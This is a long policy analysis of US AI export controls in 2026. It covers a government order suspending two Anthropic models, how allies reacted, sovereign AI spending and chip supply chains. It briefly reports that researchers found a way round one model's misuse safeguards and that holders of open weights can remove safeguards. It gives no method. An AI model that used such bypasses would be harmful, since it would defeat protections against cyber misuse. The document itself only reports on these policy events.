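There is little sign so far that the controls have convinced Beijing of this. If they had, it would probably concentrate its scarce chips in a few enormous training projects and stop companies giving away their best models. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, including in factories, hospitals and schools, rather than to build AGI. Developers focus on making models cheaper to run, and the government has made robotics a priority in its latest five-year plan and a main target of a $138 billion investment fund.

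Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year. By comparison, four large American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about $160 billion each.

However, a country that can't get enough chips will emphasise efficiency and practical uses whether or not it wants superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Chan himself attributes China's approach partly to its shortages of compute and capital, and some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about building AGI. China's 2017 national AI plan is better evidence of its aims, because it emphasised using AI across industry and public services five years before the chip rules. However, China also wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

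The controls do seem to have changed Beijing's view of chips. Chan says the restrictions on Huawei and on ASML's best machines under the first Trump administration, followed by the rules of 2022 and 2023, shocked the Chinese leadership. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, especially in semiconductors. Beijing is clearly racing to stop depending on American suppliers, but that is a different goal from building superintelligence first.

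China's view of the most advanced models may be changing too. In July 2026 MacCarthy reported that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users, and that the authorities had told people to uninstall Anthropic's models. He attributes the restrictions on Chinese models to fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, two days after his article, so any such policy was not yet stopping the best Chinese models from becoming public.

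## What have American restrictions told allied governments?

Twice in a year and a half, the United States restricted AI technology for countries it has promised to defend. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the world into three tiers and put many allies in the middle tier. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it sent one company a letter that treated allies and rivals alike, and users around the world lost access within hours.

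### Three tiers

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes three camps in Washington's months-long argument over how widely to share AI. The first wanted to keep the best chips and models among a few close allies, because a model's weights are easier to steal from a data centre in a half-friendly country and more countries in the race would leave everyone less time for testing. The second wanted to sell as widely as possible before Chinese suppliers could compete. It could point to Saudi Arabia, which faced limits on buying American chips and had invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The third wanted to sell in return for concessions.

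The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published a week before it left office, took something from each camp:

| Tier | Countries | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most powerful unpublished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Canada | Almost no limits | Free to companies based there |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions | Licence required |
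| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Fifty thousand H100s is less computing power than Huawei now has at its Horinger site alone. But the cap had large exceptions. A buyer could order about 1,700 chips a year without counting against its country's cap, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double the cap. Approved companies from the top tier could exceed the cap by placing up to 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company based in a middle-tier country could apply for an allowance, separate from the country's cap, of up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. So Poland could have hosted many more than 50,000 chips if Washington approved the companies that wanted to install them.

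The rule put ten European Union members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. It also put 19 of NATO's 32 members in the middle tier, including Poland, which spends a larger share of its national income on defence than the United States does. On the day Washington announced the rule, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to the limits on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland also objected.

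The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. One reason the Commerce Department gave was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. In the same week President Trump announced large AI data centre deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both been in the second tier.

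No one was denied chips under the caps, so the rule isn't evidence of how allies behave when access stops. The Polish government did learn that a defence treaty doesn't guarantee equal access to technology, and that a new president can replace a published ranking of countries with individual deals. The 18 governments in the top rank, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, had less reason to worry, because the United States had officially listed them as countries that could be trusted with almost everything.

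### The order against Anthropic

Access to Anthropic's strongest models was a diplomatic issue before the US government restricted it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The first participants were American, which annoyed foreign diplomats, according to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). On 22 May Japan's finance minister said the US Treasury secretary had told her of plans to give Japan early access, according to *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (The Nation, Thailand, 2026). In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered access to the EU.

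On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, saying that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. The order did not cover American users, but it took effect at once. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

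Lutnick said officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern (Reuters, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The immediate cause of the controls was a report by Amazon researchers on a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only after the company refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks accused Anthropic of putting the continued sale of a consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness".

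Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the method was narrow and exposed minor flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

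Both sides had reasons to present the dispute in their own favor. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, publicly supported Anthropic, though people who use such models for cyber defense also have an interest in keeping access to them. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't determine how serious the problem was.

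The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that one of the two grounds Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries such as China and Russia, and that nobody had used it before to justify a worldwide requirement covering every foreigner. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

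### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign nationals working for those partners or for Anthropic. More than 100 American institutions got access back, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The controls still applied to every organisation not on the list, and the exemption did not cover Fable 5.

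The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over its foreign Glasswing partners.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about weaknesses and a share of its computing power for joint research. The administration could therefore argue that the order had worked, though Anthropic could reply that it would have built the filter without a worldwide shutdown.

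### What allies said and did

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded on 14 June, two days after the order. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) connects the remark to his wider aim of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States.

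The same day, Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said emergency measures of this kind "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). On 15 June, according to *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026), Virkkunen described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk. She had made the same argument against the Diffusion Rule. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, wanted to go further and reserve part of the European market for European technology.

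Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House over the weekend to exempt Britain, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An American official called exempting another country "completely illogical" because the aim was to protect American technology (Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), citing the New York Post). Lutnick gave a slightly different reason. If the danger was Chinese or Russian military intelligence, an exemption for British hospitals would carry some risk of leaks, but it would not be illogical.

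The G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. At dinner on the first evening, several delegations discussed wider access and a "trusted partners" scheme with American officials, mainly Lutnick. The partners could be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). CEPA says Lutnick pitched the scheme, and warns that it would make access a privilege Washington could remove at will.

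President Emmanuel Macron of France, the host, said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reported that he also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, and he expected progress on access within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly.

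The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) advised Japan's government to diversify its AI suppliers, secure a domestic base and take part early in writing American safety standards. Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

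Rival developers moved faster than governments. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model any company could download and run without worrying about borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, call these releases the market's reply to the order. The advertising may have been a reply, but leading models take too long to train to have been started in response, so they must have been nearly finished when the order came. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models had under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and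 that by 2026 they had about 61 percent among its top models. Most of that period came before the order.

| Date in 2026 | Reaction | What it committed anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 June | Z.ai and Rio publish models | Marketing of existing work |
| 14 June | Carney calls for diversification | Nothing specific |
| 13 to 15 June | Britain asks for an exemption | Some political embarrassment when Washington refused |
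| 15 June | Virkkunen calls for cooperation and less dependence | Nothing new |
| 17 June | Macron promises more funding | Public money, if France spends it |
| Late June | The EU and several European governments join Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain group | Closer cooperation with Washington |
| 1 July | The Commission says it will intensify talks with Anthropic | Continued reliance on an American model |

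Macron's promise came closest to a costly move away from American AI, and it was still only a promise. The EU joined Pax Silica while the order was still in force. The Commission had proposed its plan for technological sovereignty before 12 June, so the plan can't count as a response to the order, although the order gave its supporters a much better argument. (Whether these plans lead to lasting investment is a question for the next section.)

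Kerry expects the damage to trust to last. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how American intelligence collected data from internet companies. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European courts have since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Thirteen years of distrust have led to lawsuits, local data centres and new rules, but American companies still dominate cloud computing in Europe.

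### Was Washington right to act first?

The best defence of the order is that a government may not have time to consult allies when it believes a dangerous capability is already available to the public. Anyone with an account could use Fable 5. Consulting a dozen allies would have taken days, and each conversation would have spread knowledge of the weakness. A developer can also restore a hosted model as quickly as it withdrew it, so an unnecessary shutdown does limited and mostly temporary harm, while a successful attack on a bank or power grid might do much more. Even Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, though it wants the law to set out the process.

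The timing partly supports this defence. The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration first contacted the company on the Friday of the order. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a request to act, then the request, the refusal and the order all came on the same day. An administration in that much of a hurry could hardly have negotiated with London and Tokyo first. It didn't consult widely at home either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global (2026)).

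But the emergency ended that evening, when Anthropic switched off both models everywhere. Nobody could then use them for an attack, and the US government had as much time as it wanted to talk to its allies. The refusals to Britain came after that. Urgency explains the letter of 12 June much better than it explains the decision two weeks later to restore access only to American organisations.

An American official could still say that hospitals and power companies at home came first. That policy is reasonable, and allies would probably do the same, but it also confirms their fear that they will have to wait when access is scarce.

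### What a reasonable ally should infer

The firmest conclusion is that access can end overnight. Allies already knew that an American company could switch off its own servers, but they learned that Washington would order it to, without warning and under a legal theory that BIS's published opinions gave them no reason to expect. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access again when it sees fit.

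The order covered only two new models from one company, which was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, so allies shouldn't treat it as a threat to all American AI. The EU still had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Regnier. The dispute may have made the administration harsher, but it probably wasn't the only reason for the order, because OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request. A cautious ally should expect interruptions mainly with any American company's new models that are unusually good at cyberattacks, which are also the models its cyber defenders most want.

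The evidence on how Washington treats its allies is more mixed than the angry reactions suggest. In the first few days an exemption for Britain might have achieved little, since Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were British. That excuse no longer applied on 26 June, when the Commerce Department approved organisations by name. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), all of them were American. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 when the French government could not. The list also left out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Washington didn't use the list of 18 trusted countries it already had from the Diffusion Rule.

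Even after the reversal, an ally should worry mainly about a long cutoff. Suppose a cutoff like June's happens once every two years and lasts 18 days. Users would lose the model on about 2.5 percent of days, and a second supplier would be far cheaper than training a rival model. If one cutoff in ten lasted a year, the average loss would rise to about 7 percent of days, and more than two-thirds of it would come from the rare long cutoffs. The June order is little evidence of how likely a long cutoff is, because the dispute was over a weakness that Anthropic could fix in two weeks. A model that was dangerous even with its safeguards working might stay restricted for much longer.

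The order also hurt Americans, which probably shortened it. American customers lost their tools, American security experts protested, and *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), sent by members of Congress, questioned the precedent. Nobody outside the administration knows whether this pressure, the new filter or the diplomacy at Evian mattered most. But if AI companies learn to check their users' nationality reliably, Washington could cut off foreigners alone, and far fewer Americans would complain. Allies would then lose the partial protection they had in June because the shutdown also affected Americans.

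The formal reversal also did not give everyone immediate access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute the new model before launch, although comparable American organisations got it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist to please the administration. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and no known government order required it to withhold the model. OpenAI had let the same institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September, so British access then depended on the company.

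## Do allies respond by building their own AI?

Dozens of governments now pay for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state can keep running without another government's permission. Most of the programmes began before the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and about half have an American partner. So far they have given some countries a fallback but have not produced a new contender for the best model.

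### Why customers insure themselves

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why a country might pay for an alternative that is worse than what it can already buy. Its main example is American financial services. A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join, and a national system gains only from the country's own banks. The dominant system is therefore the best, and its size makes it hard to replace. AI has similar economics, because a developer pays to train a model once, however many customers use it.

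In the model, each government first decides whether to tax or ban the dominant state's service and whether to subsidise its own. The dominant state then demands money or political concessions from foreign firms and threatens to cut off any that refuse. A firm will accept any demand that leaves it better off than losing the service would. So the dominant state can demand concessions worth the whole difference between how well the firm does with the service and how well it could do without it.

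Suppose a country earns 100 a year using American AI. Its own AI industry has few customers, so the country would earn only 70 if Washington cut off access. Washington can therefore demand concessions worth 30 a year, which would leave the country with 70. If the country bans American AI instead, its own industry grows and it earns 80. It is better off with the ban, so Washington gets no concessions, and the two countries together lose 20 a year.

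In the basic model every country reasons this way, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had been able to coerce them. Each country that leaves also makes the shared system less valuable to those who remain, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

The dominant state can do better by limiting its own demands. If Washington could promise never to take more than a tenth of the value, the country would keep 90 and stay, and Washington would get 10 instead of nothing. But the promise must come early enough. If other countries' departures have already cut the value of American AI to 85, the country would keep only 76.5 and still prefer to leave. Clayton and colleagues suggest that powerful states support bodies like the World Trade Organization partly to make such promises believable.

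Complete separation is an extreme result, as the paper acknowledges, and it depends on the dominant state taking all the gains from the relationship. The model also assumes that each country can build its alternative entirely from its own resources, but almost every national AI programme needs American chips.

The theory fits American deals in the Gulf better than it fits the June order. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for access to chips. The June order made no demands of foreign users, so a British hospital could not have kept its access by making concessions. Allies would need a promise about access to protect them from another cutoff of that kind, because a promise to limit demands would not cover it.

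### Why a modest alternative is worth so much

A country doesn't have to replace most of its American technology to become much harder to threaten. In the model, the damage from a cutoff depends on ω, the share of a country's foreign supply that the dominant state controls, and on σ, which measures how easily one supplier's product can stand in for another's. A cutoff multiplies the effective price of foreign supply by

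(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1)).

| Share the dominant state controls | Price multiple if suppliers are hard to swap (σ = 2) | Price multiple if they are easy to swap (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |

In the middle column, a country that moves 15 percent of its purchases to other suppliers, from 95 to 80 percent dependence, cuts the price rise from 20-fold to 5-fold. Moving another 30 percent only brings it down to 2-fold. (The damage to the whole economy is smaller than these multiples, because a country can also use domestic products and spends only part of its income on any one service.)

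Clayton and colleagues don't estimate σ for AI. It is probably high for summarising documents, since an office can change models in a day. It must be much lower for finding software flaws, where the best Chinese open-weight model tested in July did far worse than the best American ones.

The formula also assumes fixed prices, which is reasonable when one small country loses its supplier. If Washington cut off many allies at once, as it did in June, they would all turn to the same few alternative suppliers, which might not have enough chips to serve them.

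### Who is spending

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China that invest in domestic computing, models or data. It listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions when it launched in April, according to consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by one of the index's authors. The August update, CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), counts 184 in 67 countries.

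The update covers projects up to the end of June, so it can't show how governments responded to the order. It does show that they had already launched 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. In February, CNAS (2026) reported that many countries were already hedging against Washington restricting access or changing the rules. But governments also want local jobs, control over sensitive data and models that work well in their own languages, and the project counts don't separate these motives.

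The number of projects is a poor measure of how much money is invested. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that ten countries account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment, with the UAE and Japan alone accounting for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. Forty percent of the countries in the index have only one project.

More than three-fifths of the computing and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the computing projects. About half of the projects added since January 2026 have no disclosed foreign partner. Governments may be becoming more self-reliant, or they may only have published fewer details.

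The table combines CNAS's project list with a survey of national programmes by Woodward and Rogoyski and EU announcements:

| Programme | Under way by | Money | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Early 2024 | About $148 billion reportedly invested at home and abroad | American chips, on American conditions |
| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN, a state-backed company) | May 2026 | Over $100 billion planned | American technology |
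| Japan | April 2026 | One of the two largest disclosed totals | Parts from global supply chains |
| South Korea (A.X K1 model) | December 2025 | Public share undisclosed | Nvidia chips |
| India | 2025 | Partly foreign, including a supercomputer paid for by the UAE | Foreign capital and chips |
| EU "gigafactories" | February 2025 | Up to €10 billion of public money, mostly from future budgets | American chips |

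India has 11 projects, the most of any country in the index, but they include language models for schools and health services as well as large computing sites. Japan funds selected domestic models and computing as a fallback while continuing to buy abroad. South Korea has gone further and trained a large model from scratch.

In the Gulf, "sovereign" often describes where the data is kept. CNAS lists an Abu Dhabi government cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The cloud keeps government data inside the emirate, but because the American company Oracle operates it, it offers less protection against an American order than a data centre run by a local company would.

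### Europe's plan

The European Union announced its main plan on 3 June, nine days before the June order. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) proposed two laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not risk depending on others for technology that keeps hospitals and power grids running. The package would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud and AI services (Daily Sabah, *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity*, 2026), and it aims to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years (Chandler, *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*, 2026).

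The EU package's headline sums include €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and an extra €120 billion for semiconductors. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of these sums are money the EU hopes to attract, largely from private investors.

The most concrete part of Europe's effort is a plan for up to seven very large computing centres, called gigafactories. The EU first announced the plan in February 2025, before the June order, and 77 groups then expressed interest, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The competition to build the centres opened after the order, on 30 July 2026, but *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the programme, had said it would open in February 2026 or later.

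Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) puts public funding for the gigafactories at up to €10 billion and expected private investment at another €20 billion. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* gives EU funding limits of €500 million for each of four projects and €1 billion for each of three larger ones, so the EU's own share of the public money is at most €5 billion. Most of the public money will come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

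Governments have been slow to commit their share of the funding. On 5 November the organisers moved one of the two deadlines to February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The original plan was to choose winners in early 2027 and have the first centres running 18 months later, so none is likely to open before the second half of 2028.

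Even then, Europe would be behind. Earlier plans gave each gigafactory about 100,000 chips. Seven of that size would have about 700,000 in total, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 at one site. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the builders get hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

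CNAS correctly concludes that national data centres shift a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another, but that shift would still make a cutoff less sudden. A hosted model can become unavailable within hours, as Anthropic's did. Chips in a European-run data centre would keep working after Washington stopped selling new ones, so Europe would have a few years to respond before its computing power became badly outdated.

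### What a middle power can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries should buy the ability to run AI and stop trying to match the companies that build the best models. Their estimates show why:

| Aim | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Adapt an open-weight model to a national language or a particular field | Under $10 million per model |
| Test models and train people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
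| Run open-weight or licensed models at home for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Train one leading model in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Train one leading model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Buy a cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| Build a one-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion |

Some of these figures come from consultants and trade websites, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the margins of error are wide. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for better estimates to close.

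South Korea's A.X K1 shows what a smaller budget can buy. A group led by SK Telecom trained it on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, or up to 2.7 million chip-hours. Those hours would cost about $19 million at November's rental price of $7.19 an hour for the newer and faster B300. That excludes staff, data and failed experiments, but a rich country can clearly afford a model of this kind. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. About two-thirds of the national models that CNAS counts as trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion.

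Such models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Small models are often good enough for narrow tasks, and the canton can run this one without sending documents abroad.

Matching the performance of older models also gets cheaper quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the cost falls by a factor of more than 20 in three years, before counting cheaper hardware. A government can therefore always afford to build an older model, but it can't catch up that way, because the leading companies use the same better methods and spend more each year.

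Running a large model costs less than training one, but it still requires hardware. Renting 64 chips, the recommended minimum for Kimi K3, would cost about $4 million a year at the B300 price, and a government serving hospitals, ministries and power companies would need many such groups. It would also need to own the chips or rent them from a domestic company, because a foreign cloud provider could be subject to the same order as the model's developer.

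Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments contract with at least two suppliers, preferably one in each producing country, store an open-weight model at home, and practise switching to it. This seems a much better use of a small country's money than training a model from scratch, except where foreign models handle its language badly. For cyber defence, though, they call a model that lags behind the best ones "a floor, not parity", since attackers may be using something better.

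### The Chinese fallback

Chinese developers give away many of the strongest open-weight models, so the cheapest way for an ally to guard against Washington cutting off its access to AI is to download one. Developers around the world already use Chinese models heavily. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models, handled 210 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the week ending 22 November 2026. Six of its nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026).

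Chinese models had by then led for thirty weeks in a row, so their lead began in late April or early May, before the June order. The order may have helped them later, but price is a more obvious explanation for their lead.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models from all countries took 78 percent of its tokens in late November, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, which implies that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for them. Most of the tokens came from AI agents, which reread the same material many times, so a cheap model doing repetitive work can account for most of the tokens. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of the spending on writing software, the task that attracts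 the most spending, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10 percent.

Yicai Global warns that OpenRouter's figures exclude requests sent directly to developers, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that organisations run themselves. They would therefore leave out a ministry running Alibaba's Qwen on its own machines or a bank with an OpenAI contract. The figures also don't show which users are protected from a US cutoff. An American order could end a company's access to a Chinese model through an American host as easily as its access to Claude.

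Governments have been more cautious about Chinese models than OpenRouter's customers have. CNAS finds that, among national projects that name the model they built on, three-fifths of the foreign models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE.

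Beijing can't recall a model that a government has already stored, but it could stop Chinese companies from publishing the next one, perhaps after somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese networks. The stored copy would then fall further behind newer models each month. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, and a foreign government may worry about what the developer trained it to do.

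Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models too. In July 2026, after reports that the administration was considering limits, a group representing 179 technology founders and companies urged it to let American firms keep using the models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly argued for open models, saying that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied in the other direction. All of them had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and the closed developers lose customers to those models.

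An American ban wouldn't by itself delete a copy stored in a ministry in Jakarta, but it could close American download sites and hosting services. Washington could also make avoiding Chinese models a condition of selling chips, much as it limited the UAE's cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and have enough chips in their own countries to run them.

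### Competitors or customers with a fallback?

Nearly all the countries running these programmes remain customers of foreign AI companies, but with a domestic fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski find no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to building frontier AI independently. Most governments aren't trying to build it. A Swiss translation model or an Indian language model for schools puts no competitive pressure on OpenAI or DeepSeek.

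The programmes could still affect the race between the leaders. They give Nvidia more customers, and so more money to develop its next chips. The planned five-gigawatt campus in the UAE could give American companies more computing power if they rent much of it. And each ally that can run a Chinese model at home is harder for Washington to pressure, including over what it buys from China.

Some of these customers could become competitors if progress at the frontier slowed, because well-funded followers could then catch up for a fixed price. Woodward and Rogoyski see signs that growth in computing power is already slowing, but they don't expect this to stop costs from rising. A long American cutoff could also create a competitor if it led the EU to pool its money behind one large effort. The EU did this for satellite navigation, though Galileo took 17 years from the Commission's 1999 plan to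 its first services.

For now, the waste that Clayton and colleagues predict looks modest, because few countries have given up American AI to protect themselves. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes a federal programme, open to applications since April, that helps American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. CNAS wants Washington to make foreign access more predictable so that partners build with American technology instead of developing alternatives. This proposal is close to the theory's conclusion that a dominant state should bind itself, but a sales programme does not prevent the Commerce Department from sending another letter.

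## Why do supplier countries join controls or break ranks?

Refusing to sell China a chipmaking tool achieves little if another country sells China a similar one. China's imports of these tools reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times the level a decade earlier, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls. Over that decade, the American share fell from 23 to 9 percent, and most of the growth in imports came from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore.

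American companies lost less than those percentages suggest. Nine percent of $51.1 billion is $4.6 billion, nearly twice the value of the earlier 23 percent share, and American toolmakers also export from factories in Singapore. But foreign suppliers took most of a fast-growing market. A unilateral control, which one country adopts without the agreement of other supplier countries, therefore works only if those countries can't or won't fill the gap.

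### Who makes what

The American Action Forum puts the American share of the value added in chipmaking tools at 41 percent, with Europe and Japan at 24 percent each. The countries specialise, so Washington needs different partners for different tools:

| Country | Main products | Who else could supply them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Japan for many of them, and increasingly China |
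| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Nobody for the most advanced, Japan for some others |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron's tools, Nikon and Canon lithography | The United States and the Netherlands for many of them |
| Germany | Zeiss optics and Trumpf lasers for ASML | Nobody soon |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix memory chips, some tools | Micron in the United States, and Chinese companies for simpler memory |
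| Taiwan | TSMC's advanced chips | Samsung and Intel, in part |

### When does holding back pay?

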